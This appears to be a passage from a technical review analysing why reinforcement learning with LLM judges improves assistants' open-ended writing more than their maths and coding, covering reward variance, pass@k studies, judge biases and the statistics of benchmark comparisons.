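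How well a judge detects errors also depends on the wording of the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of why a system denied a request. An explanation is valid if changing the facts it names would get the request allowed. Three recent models rated, from 1 to 5, whether the stated reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or a 5, and rated a valid explanation above an invalid one only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. When the question was whether changing exactly those facts would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna rated the valid explanation higher 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B did so 92% of the time. Both models could evidently tell the difference when asked about the outcome. Some of a judge's failure to notice errors may therefore come from a vague rubric, and a developer could reduce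 it without supplying any correct answers.

Judges have also improved a good deal. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer in 350 difficult pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises the original results, in which GPT-4o often did only marginally better than guessing and reward models were right 59% to 64% of the time. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Kimi-K3 scores 93.5% on JudgeBench, Qwen 3.6-27B 90.9% and Gemma-4-31B 88.3%, though these fall to 80.5%, 87.0% and 77.3% in a second condition. Judges like these would produce a substantial reward gap on many problems that GPT-4o could not judge reliably. If gains follow the reward, the contrast between writing and maths should shrink as judges get better, except on problems too hard for the judges.

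This makes it harder for the view to explain the original finding. The two judges had 24 and 32 billion parameters and the assistant had three billion, so the judges could probably solve many of the problems that the assistant got wrong. But they had to give a brief explanation followed by a score, which left little room for a long calculation, and the score covered a conversation of up to five exchanges. Scoring matched pairs of right and wrong solutions with the same judges and rubric would show how large the gap was.

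### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The formula for the best policy cannot be the whole explanation, because taken literally it predicts that the assistant would become excellent at mathematics. Suh and colleagues set the strength of the KL penalty to 0.001. At that setting, a half-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(0.5/0.001), or exp(500). Nearly every solution at the optimum would therefore be correct, if the model could produce a correct one at all. Training ended after about 300 steps, far short of that optimum, so what an assistant learned depended on which properties of its answers changed fastest.

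The covariance result also bears on how fast the reward rises. When f is the reward itself, its covariance with the reward is the reward's variance, so the average reward rises slowly when a model's answers all receive similar scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for gradient-based training, the kind that developers use. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound that scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its former value, the bound becomes ten times as long. This holds even for a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly, because such a reward can still give the answers nearly equal scores.

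Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They trained Pythia on several imperfect copies of this "true" reward, which ranked 59% to 66% of Pythia's own answer pairs correctly. They also trained it on a version that ranked every pair correctly but had its scores squeezed together, so that their variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the imperfect copies. The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the training data, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. The comparison covered only a few rewards, and including the deliberately squeezed one probably strengthened the correlation. Accuracy still mattered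 in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect substitute and sometimes fell.

If a yes-or-no property is worth d points and is unrelated to everything else in the score, it adds p(1−p)·d² to the variance, where p is the fraction of responses that have the property. In the worked example, using the user's detail adds 2.25, while correctness adds about 0.012 under the judge and 4.75 under the mechanical check. A judge's scores for maths conversations may vary enough for training to move quickly, but nearly all of that variation then comes from how the answers are presented.

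GRPO can even penalise a correct solution in these conditions. Suppose an assistant gives five replies to a maths question. Two are wrong but respond closely to what the user said, and score 9. Two are wrong and perfunctory, and score 6. The last is correct but perfunctory, and scores 6.5. The mean is 7.3 and the standard deviation 1.4, so the correct reply has an advantage of −0.57 and the update makes it less likely. Over many groups, the extra half point for correctness still favours correct solutions, but in any one group, differences in how replies treat the user can easily outweigh it.

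If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 77% of groups of five replies contain no correct one, and the scores in those groups carry no information about correctness. In groups of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*, only about 4% lack a correct reply. The common practice of training on problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time makes sense for the same reason. It keeps p(1−p), where p is the success rate, at 0.16 or more out of a maximum of 0.25, while a success rate of 5% gives less than 0.05. Razin and colleagues similarly conclude from their theory that even a well-chosen reward works quickly only if the starting model already has some probability of giving good answers.

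Stopping training when the reward levels off also favours properties with large reward gaps. Suh and colleagues kept the version of each assistant from the point where its reward on held-out conversations began to level off. In the worked example, raising 1/b from 0.5 to 2 brings the use of the user's detail to 99.8%, so further gains there would add almost nothing to the reward. Correct solutions, which are worth half a point each, reach only 12.5%. They would pass 50% at 1/b = 6, but the average reward would rise by only a fifth of a point. A developer who stopped at the plateau would therefore miss most of the improvement in maths.

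### How well the view fits the results

Length and format did not improve, which was hard to reconcile with a reward for accommodating users. This view would predict that result if the judges seldom counted words, because keeping to a limit would then have raised the reward only slightly.

The view can also explain why the choice of simulated user mattered when the judges and the rubric stayed the same. A reward gap is an average over the conversations that occur in training. If a simulated user is cooperative and explains what it wants, most replies will meet its needs, so p is already close to 1 and training on the scores can improve the assistant only a little. If the user holds back information, the scores are more likely to distinguish attentive replies from inattentive ones. The initial assistant scored lower with the fine-tuned simulator, averaging 6.1 out of 10 against 6.85 with the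 role-played user. However, a proper test would have to measure how much the scores varied within each group of five conversations, which these averages don't show.

The same results could also reflect how rarely the model solves hard problems, which weakens this view. Improvement depends on p(1−p) as well as on the reward gap, and a three-billion-parameter model may solve so few hard problems that even a large reward would teach it little. Neither WildBench nor the study with people can separate a small gap from a small p, because the reward stayed the same throughout the main comparison.

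Changing the reward while keeping the model and the requests the same would distinguish between them. If a program checks the answers, the gap for correctness becomes the full value of the reward. The gap for tone, or for remembering what the user said, falls to about zero unless correct solutions differ from wrong ones in those respects. In the worked example, correct solutions would rise from 5% to 89%, while use of the user's detail would stay at 50%. The view therefore predicts that, as long as the starting model can already solve some of the problems, rewarding correct answers will reverse the pattern, with maths and code improving most and writing least.

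## The view that problem-solving ability is mostly fixed before this training

Training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one, and this limit may explain more of the gap between conversation and tasks with correct answers than the judges' scores do. On this view, a language model acquires nearly all of its problem-solving ability in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Later training mainly changes which of its possible answers it tends to give. Almost any model can already write in different tones and at different lengths, so training has plenty of good stories and edits to reinforce. It has little to reinforce if the model almost never finds the proof a question calls for. Writing would then improve more than mathematics even if the judge caught every error.

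### Early evidence from exams and imitation

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams before and after training it on human feedback. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Each prompt included worked examples from a similar exam, with explanations and answers, so even the earlier version had examples of what an answer should look like. The comparison therefore measured the model's knowledge more than whether it had learned to behave like an assistant.

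The result fits the explanation based on rewards just as well. Training on human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, which may not be the answers that score well on exams. This training barely changed exam performance, but other training might have raised it. An average can also hide gains on some exams and losses on others.

Two months later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment (here, the training that turns it into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, 750 of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and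 wikiHow, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, yet the model could already hold one, and adding 30 dialogues made it dramatically better at this. It is therefore plausible that conversation takes fewer examples to teach than mathematics. But the main evidence was preference ratings, on requests that ranged from trip plans to alternate history. These ratings support the claim about format but can hardly test the claim that capabilities stay the same.

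*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models that developers had trained to imitate a stronger chatbot's answers. Imitation improved the models' style, persona and adherence to instructions, and hired raters had trouble telling them from the original. But the models fell short in factuality, coding and problem solving, even though they had a stronger model's answers to learn from. This training used no reward from a judge, so a poor reward cannot explain the weak results in coding.

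Critics object that the hypothesis is too vague to be settled by results like these. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that the success of superficial methods does not show how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters have also relied on different kinds of evidence. Some show that a few examples suffice, some that training need change only a few parameters, and others that a well-designed prompt can replace training. Any one of these can be true without the others, and none of them defines what a capability is. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts might be said either to have the ability or to lack it, and much of the dispute since 2025 has been about such cases.

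### Comparing models over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. Ordinary accuracy is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

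pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Averaging over all the problems gives the benchmark's score.

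Accuracy can rise while pass@k falls, as a hypothetical test of ten problems shows. Before training, a model solves each problem on 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves eight of them on half its attempts and never solves the other two, so its accuracy rises from 10% to 40%. But the original model overtakes the trained one at 16 attempts per problem, and at 64 it solves 99.9% of the problems on average, compared with 80% for the trained model.

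Yue and colleagues found crossing curves of this kind on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up when given tens or hundreds. Tests of coding and of mathematics with images showed the same pattern. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model's results during training on 2,000 competition-style problems. The new problems in the table are 821 others from the same collection.

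| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, but the share of them that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. After step 150, most of the improvement was on the training problems. Some of the early gain probably came from learning to present an answer, since Yue and colleagues gave the original models no worked examples and often got unformatted or nonsensical replies.

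Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved 19 of those. For two AIME problems, the original model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, similar to those it gave its own more typical answers. They concluded that training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

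They attribute this to the number of possible texts. A program learning to play Go can start from random moves and still discover good ones, but random text almost never solves a maths problem. Pretraining makes the search feasible by steering the model towards sensible attempts. It also keeps the model close to the kinds of reasoning it already uses, because departures from them mostly produce nonsense and get no reward.

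Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the original model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues plotted. This seems to contradict the earlier work on imitation, but the training material differed, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions contain long chains of reasoning that show a student model how to reach the answer. Training after pretraining can therefore extend what a model can solve, and the superficial alignment hypothesis is too strong if it covers every kind of later training. A narrower claim, limited to reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, still stands.

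Even that claim does not by itself explain why an assistant's maths would fail to improve. If problem-solving ability means how often a model reaches a correct result, it rose a great deal in this experiment. A person who asks a maths question usually gets one answer and cares whether it is right. The original model solved 10% of the new problems in one attempt and 69% within 256 attempts (pass@256), so training could achieve a lot by making its existing solutions more common. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's accuracy was still more than 40 percentage points below the original's pass@256. An assistant whose maths does not improve may therefore still have plenty of unused ability.

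### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also solve problems by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that scores at large k can therefore mislead when the set of possible answers is limited. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. In the invented test above, the original model scores 100% when τ is 5% and zero when τ is 20%, while the trained model scores 80% both times. So which model can solve more problems depends on how reliable a solution has to be.

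Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six. The curves also crossed for coding, where a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

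One of the solutions they print as correct is less convincing. In the problem, 900 residents own various combinations of four things, and the model must find how many own all four. It twice reaches an impossible result and starts again. On its last attempt, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and the model arrives at the right answer, 73. Its equation was sound despite these errors, so whether it solved the problem depends on how strict the marker is.

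In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard, counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on verifiable rewards. By this standard, the trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, because the original model could already solve most of the problems within a few tries. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training brought no improvement.

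Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to mark the solutions. It checked each one several times, and they inspected some of its verdicts by hand, but a bias in the marking towards the trained model's tidier presentation would also produce a lasting gap between the two models. Still, their results make it doubtful that the original model "already had" every solution counted in its pass@1024 score.

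They also show how rewarding only final answers can improve the reasoning behind them. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning does so with probability β. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, sound attempts earn α − β more on average than flawed ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common if α > β. This requires some sound attempts to begin with, since otherwise training can reinforce only the flawed attempts that happened to succeed.

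### How often training sees a correct solution

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a right-or-wrong reward has no effect when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With n independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

The table gives this chance for the group sizes used by Suh and colleagues (5), *DeepSeek-R1* (16) and *DeepSeekMath* (64).

| Success rate on one attempt | Groups of 5 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
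|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 23% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 6% |

A rare success has a strong effect. If one attempt in a group of five is right, the group's mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.4, which gives the correct attempt an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5. If this raises the success rate from 1% to 5%, mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong attempts, become more than four times as common, and progress speeds up. On a problem with a success rate of 0.1%, training in groups of five would take about 200 groups to produce one success, and by then it may have changed the model in other ways.

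*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how training can destroy an ability. If a model usually takes a wrong approach to a problem and occasionally the right one, it may settle on the wrong approach during training before it ever samples the right one. The losses should therefore fall mainly on problems that the original model rarely solves. The paper proposes a method to protect those rare solutions, but it does not find solutions that the original model lacks.

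Two assumptions in the calculation make the limit look firmer than it is. The first is that the success rate on each problem changes only through attempts at that problem, but a technique learned on an easier problem may carry over. The second is that the algorithm ignores groups in which every attempt fails. GRPO does, but an algorithm that gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, without subtracting the group's mean, makes all the sampled failures less likely. This raises the total probability of other answers, some of which may be correct.

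In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such an algorithm on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. When they trained it only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. Training on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256. Ordinary training also made solvable some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but a larger number that the original could solve became unsolvable.

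A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail 256 in a row about 77% of the time, so a few "new" solutions would appear in a second sample without any training. The overall rise in pass@256 is better evidence that training added solutions, but the gains were modest. Chen and colleagues developed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19, while ordinary GRPO training reduced it to 46.7%. On two larger benchmarks, the new method roughly matched the original model.

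Their work does weaken the argument that falling curves show a fixed limit on ability. Once a model has solved a problem in one attempt out of eight, its estimated pass@256 is almost 100%, so further training on that problem cannot raise it but can still make the model's answers less varied. On two of the harder benchmarks, extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model can gain some new solutions while losing more old ones, so the net change does not show whether it learned anything new.

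Results from longer training are also mixed. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL* (2025) found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also some loss in pass@k. They also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) for statistically significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, with a particularly persistent lead on a coding benchmark. Those gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that the original models could already solve everything the trained models can. However, most published experiments have used models of no more than 32 billion parameters, and the largest developers may train for much longer.

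### What a three-billion-parameter assistant can show

The assistant in Suh and colleagues' main comparison was smaller than any model in Yue and colleagues' study. It had no training in reasoning at length, and its replies could not exceed 2,048 tokens. It may therefore have rarely solved hard problems. But the calculation for mixed groups does not apply to its training, because its judges could give different scores to five wrong solutions.

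Small size alone does not prevent improvement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports an average improvement of 15.7% on maths benchmarks after prolonged reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, half as many as Suh and colleagues' assistant. Some of this came from formatting, because the starting model did badly even on simple arithmetic until it learned to present its answers properly. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, brought the same starting model to 39.33% on the 2024 AIME. But that model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a kind of preparation that Suh and colleagues' assistant lacked and that Yue and colleagues found could extend a model's range.

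Performance also depends on how long a model's responses can be. The 7-billion-parameter model in *AceReason-Nemotron* scored 55% on the 2024 AIME while training limited its responses to about 8,000 tokens. When the limit doubled, its accuracy reached 62% within 500 steps, and its average response grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500. Many maths and code requests need far fewer tokens, but a 2,048-token limit could reduce performance on the hardest ones whatever the reward.

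The result for this assistant is therefore weak evidence that conversational training generally does not change problem-solving ability. A stronger model given the same requests would solve more of them in at least some attempts, so training would have more correct solutions to reinforce. There would still be other problems that it almost never solved. How much a model gains in maths should depend on how hard the training problems are for it, and its size is only a rough guide to that. Sampling a few hundred solutions from the initial assistant for each maths request would show how many correct ones were available for training to reinforce.

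The same measurement could test what this view predicts about better rewards. Replacing the judges with a mechanical check should help most on problems that the initial assistant solves some of the time. It should hardly help on problems where several hundred attempts contain no correct solution, because even a perfect check would give all of those attempts the same reward. To make progress on those problems, the model would have to start sampling different attempts, which it might learn to do from a stronger model's worked solutions or from practice on easier problems of the same kind. The large gains of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview fit this prediction if they came from making rare solutions common. The prediction would fail if a more accurate reward alone led a model to solve many problems that it had previously failed in thousands of attempts.

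## The view that the measurements exaggerate the difference

Part of the measured gap between open-ended work and maths may come from the tests. Scores for open-ended work can rise because answers have become longer, tidier or more confident without being better, while grading errors and small samples can hide a real gain in maths. If both happened, the real gap is smaller than the measured one, and there is less of it to attribute to the reward or the model's limits.

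### Length, layout and tone

LLM judges tend to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 mostly simple requests on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent. The correction raised Claude 3 Opus's win rate from 29.1% to 40.5% and Llama 3 70B's from 33.2% to 34.4%, which put Claude ahead. People also ranked Claude above Llama on the difficult English requests of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers.

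Other preferences also have little to do with content. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists findings that judges favour visually appealing answers, answers with a false attribution to an authority, and answers presented as the product of revision. Such preferences could widen the measured gap between kinds of task, because a neat heading doesn't make a wrong total correct but can raise the score of a blog post, which has no answer key.

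WildBench offers an optional length correction for head-to-head comparisons, which turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. A threshold of 500 characters gave the closest agreement with people's rankings. The September 2024 leaderboard lists ratings, calculated from wins and losses as in chess, with and without a length correction. Further training on preference pairs lengthened Gemma 2 9B's average answer from 2,802 characters to 4,277. Its rating rose by 27 points without the correction and by only about 10 with it.

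Length probably accounts for only some of that difference, because the correction turns wins into ties, which shrinks most gaps. Llama 3 8B wrote shorter answers after the same kind of training, averaging 2,541 characters instead of 2,975, but the correction still cut its gain from 14 points to 8. Even with shorter answers, its scores rose in every category.

Length alone may have very little effect on scores. Alazraki and colleagues had three models lengthen their answers without necessarily improving them, and a judge scored both versions out of 10. The average score rose from 7.29 to 7.31 for one model and from 7.83 to 7.86 for another, and fell from 8.06 to 7.89 for the third. Lin and colleagues point out that Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B write answers of nearly equal length but ranked 33rd and 5th of 40 models. That comparison shows that length does not outweigh large differences in quality,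 though it could still affect close decisions.

A checklist leaves a judge less freedom than a request for an overall score, because adding a heading doesn't help an essay meet a criterion such as mentioning young people. Adding checklists to WildBench's scoring raised its correlation with people's rankings from 0.905 to 0.925. But checklists can still favour long answers. An answer that covers more ground has more chances to meet a criterion, and usually no criterion penalises including too much unless the user asked for brevity. Some criteria directly require extra material, such as examples or analogies.

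A preference for fuller answers should also help assistants in maths and coding, where an answer can add explanations, worked steps and warnings. Yet numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly. The preference can therefore explain the contrast only if it affects criteria about style and content much more than criteria about results. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it for these assistants.

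### Judges with the same tastes

Suh and colleagues used different models as judges in testing than in training, but this does not guard against preferences that all five share. When Lin and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, the three ranked models very similarly. Judges would agree like this if they all recognised good answers, or if they all had the same bias. Alazraki and colleagues found that gains from training with one judge carried over to judges not used in training.

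Language models' suspected bias towards their own writing may be less general than people feared. Dou and colleagues compared five language models' ratings of documents with people's ratings, and found no sign that any of the models favoured documents written with its help.

The results for different simulated users help test whether the test judges simply share the training judges' preferences. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the simplest role-played user gained 1.2 points out of 10 from the training judges, or 56% of the gain made by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, it gained 2.5 points against 10.4, or only 24%. If the judges simply shared preferences, the two percentages should be closer. The comparison is rough because the reward covers a whole conversation and WildBench covers a single reply.

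Shared tastes explain the gaps between categories even less well. Both assistants in that comparison had learned from the same judges, so both could have picked up any style those judges liked. People in the human study praised the role-play-trained assistant for its thoroughness, complete drafts and clean structure, though they often found it stiff and heavy with bullet points. If the test judges generally liked polish, its scores should have risen too.

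### From checklist points to win rates

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 10.4 points more of the WildBench criteria than the initial assistant did, and beat it 68.4% of the time. The published margin of error shows how the wins, losses and ties were divided. Because a tie counts as half a win, a win rate of p with a share T of ties gives one result a variance of

p(1 − p) − T/4

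The margin of ±2.6 points over 1,024 conversations implies a per-conversation variance of about 0.18, which means that the trained and initial assistants met the same number of criteria in about 14% of conversations. The trained assistant met more criteria in roughly 61% and fewer in about 25%.

On average it gained only 1.2 criteria out of 11.4. An average gain that small can produce many wins if the difference between the assistants varies moderately from one conversation to the next. Suppose the difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Then

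win rate ≈ Φ( average gain / s )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A gain of 10.4 points and a win rate of 68.4% require s to be about 21.7 points, or two and a half criteria. Rounded to whole criteria, the same bell curve also produces ties in about 14% of conversations, which matches the estimate from the margin of error. It predicts the other assistants' win rates closely as well:

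| Simulated user in training | Gain in criteria met | Win rate from the formula | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-play | 2.5 points | 54.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 5.5 points | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real openings and varied personalities | 6.6 points | 61.9% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion parameters | 10.4 points | 68.4% (used to set s) | 68.4% |
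| Fine-tuned, 32 billion parameters | 13.7 points | 73.6% | 75.0% |

When two assistants are nearly equal, each extra point of checklist satisfaction adds almost two points to the win rate. Suh and colleagues report the category gaps in checklist points, so this effect does not inflate the contrast between writing and maths.

The bell curve also gives an estimate of how much a length correction like WildBench's might matter. If a win by a single criterion counts as slight, and the trained assistant's answer was much longer in every such win, the correction would turn all of those wins into ties and lower the assistant's win rate from 68% to about 60%. Length could have a larger effect than this if it often gained an answer two or more criteria, because the correction would leave those wins in place. Suh and colleagues report no length-adjusted result.

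### Errors in grading correctness

Grading mistakes can hide an improvement in maths even if the grader has no bias towards either assistant. Let q be the share of solutions that are right. If the grader passes a share a of wrong solutions and fails a share b of right ones, the share it passes is

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − a − b)q

The measured change in q, the share of answers that are right, equals the real change multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the two error rates. If both error rates are 20%, this factor is 0.6. An assistant that improves from 30% right to 35% right then appears to improve from 38% to 41%, a gain of three points instead of five.

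Smaller gains need much larger tests. Suppose each assistant makes one attempt at every problem, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of finding the improvement from 30% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level. An exam marked against an answer key would need about 1,400 problems. With the error-prone grader it would need about 4,200. (Both figures treat the two assistants' results as independent. Comparing them problem by problem would reduce the numbers.)

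The three models that graded the WildBench checklists had no reference answers. Taking a majority vote among them helps if they make different mistakes. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a five-point gain is measured as about four points. If all three fail on the same hard problems, voting changes nothing, and the gain is measured as three points, as it would be with one grader.

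Grading errors affect open-ended criteria too, so they widen the gap between tasks only if graders are worse at recognising correct results than at recognising a suitable tone. Human ratings of writing are also imprecise. In 186 cases in the study by Dou and colleagues, two people wrote about the same topic with help from the same assistant. Their ratings of their finished documents differed in 74% of these cases, and by more than one point out of ten in 42.5%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between the documents, because each person had a separate conversation with the assistant.

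Grading errors can also create an apparent improvement in maths. If an assistant still solves 30% of its problems but explains its wrong solutions more persuasively, the grader might pass 30% of those wrong solutions instead of 20%. The measured pass rate would then rise from 38% to 45%. The effect of grading errors on a maths score therefore depends on whether training also changes how often the grader passes wrong solutions.

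Checklists also dilute gains in correctness. If two of the roughly eleven criteria for a maths conversation depend on the result and the rest concern explanation and layout, a five-point rise in correct solutions would add only 0.9 points to the satisfaction rate. Grading errors of 20% would reduce that to about half a point. Suh and colleagues removed much of this dilution by looking at numerical accuracy separately. Using problems with an answer key would have removed all of it, along with the grading errors, but none of their evaluations did so.

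### How small a gain each category can reveal

WildBench's twelve categories average about 85 conversations each. The smallest gap that a test can reliably detect in a category depends on this number and on how much the difference between two assistants' scores varies from one conversation to another. For the two trained assistants in the category comparison, the overall gap of 7.9 points and win rate of 63.9% imply that this difference has a standard deviation of about 22 points. The table gives the gap that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level. Subtracting the two scores within each conversation gives a more sensitive test than comparing overall averages, because it removes the effect of some requests being harder than others.

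| Conversations in the category | Differences within each conversation | Two separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 points | 17 points |
| 85 | 7 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 1,024 (the whole benchmark) | 2 points | 4 points |

With 85 conversations, the more sensitive test would detect a maths gap of 7.9 points about nine times out of ten, but a gap of four points only about four times out of ten. The maths result makes it unlikely that the assistant improved as much in maths as on the whole benchmark, but the test could easily have missed a gain half that size. These figures assume that scores vary as much in maths conversations as elsewhere.

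Small samples also exaggerate the differences between categories. If the true gap were 7.9 points in all twelve categories, and each had 85 conversations, chance alone would make the three largest measured gaps about 11.8, 10.6 and 9.8 points on average, and the smallest about 4. The reported gaps in creative writing, role playing and editing are only a little higher, at 12.9, 11.8 and 10.2. A four-point gap in a category of 85 conversations would usually not be statistically significant, so training that helped equally in every category could still appear to help a lot in some and fail in at least one.

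The order of the categories is stronger evidence of a real difference between kinds of task than the sizes of the gaps are. If the order were random, maths and coding would take the bottom two places one time in 66. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Suh and colleagues proposed their explanation after seeing the results, and might have proposed a different one if another pair had come last. Even so, maths and coding are the natural categories to pick out as having correct answers.

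Room to improve also varies between categories, but in WildBench's overall scores weak models have more of it in maths. GPT-4o scored 59.1 on creative tasks and 57.3 on maths and data analysis, while Llama 2 7B scored 29.8 and −7.2. The two models therefore differ by 29.3 points on creative tasks and 64.5 on maths, so the benchmark can register large differences in mathematical performance, and a small assistant could improve a lot without reaching the top of the scale.

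The assistant's starting score on tasks with correct answers may have been close to zero, where the same relative improvement adds fewer points. Multiplying the odds of success by 1.5 raises a success rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 10% only to 14%. Whether these improvements count as equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. The odds rise by the same factor, but a user whose maths problems were solved 10% of the time gets only about four more correct answers per hundred.

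The mix of tasks in a benchmark can matter as much as the scoring. Only about 6% of AlpacaEval's requests concern coding and 3% maths. Llama 3 8B after preference training scores 44.7% on AlpacaEval, against 34.4% for the much larger Llama 3 70B, even with the correction for length. On WildBench, the smaller model is nearly level in creative tasks (50.6 against 54.3) but far behind in maths and data analysis (24.0 against 42.1). Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and method of evaluation for making the larger model look weak. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval would have missed most of the smaller model's remaining weaknesses.

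### What people preferred, and why

Blind comparisons by people are the best way to check whether open-ended gains exist only in language models' scores. In the human study by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its blind comparisons with the initial assistant, so the preferences of language-model judges cannot account for the whole improvement.

People may share some of the judges' tastes, however. Across 14 models that Lin and colleagues compared, average answer length correlated at 0.55 with people's ratings on Chatbot Arena. This may be because better models write longer answers, because length impresses people, or both.

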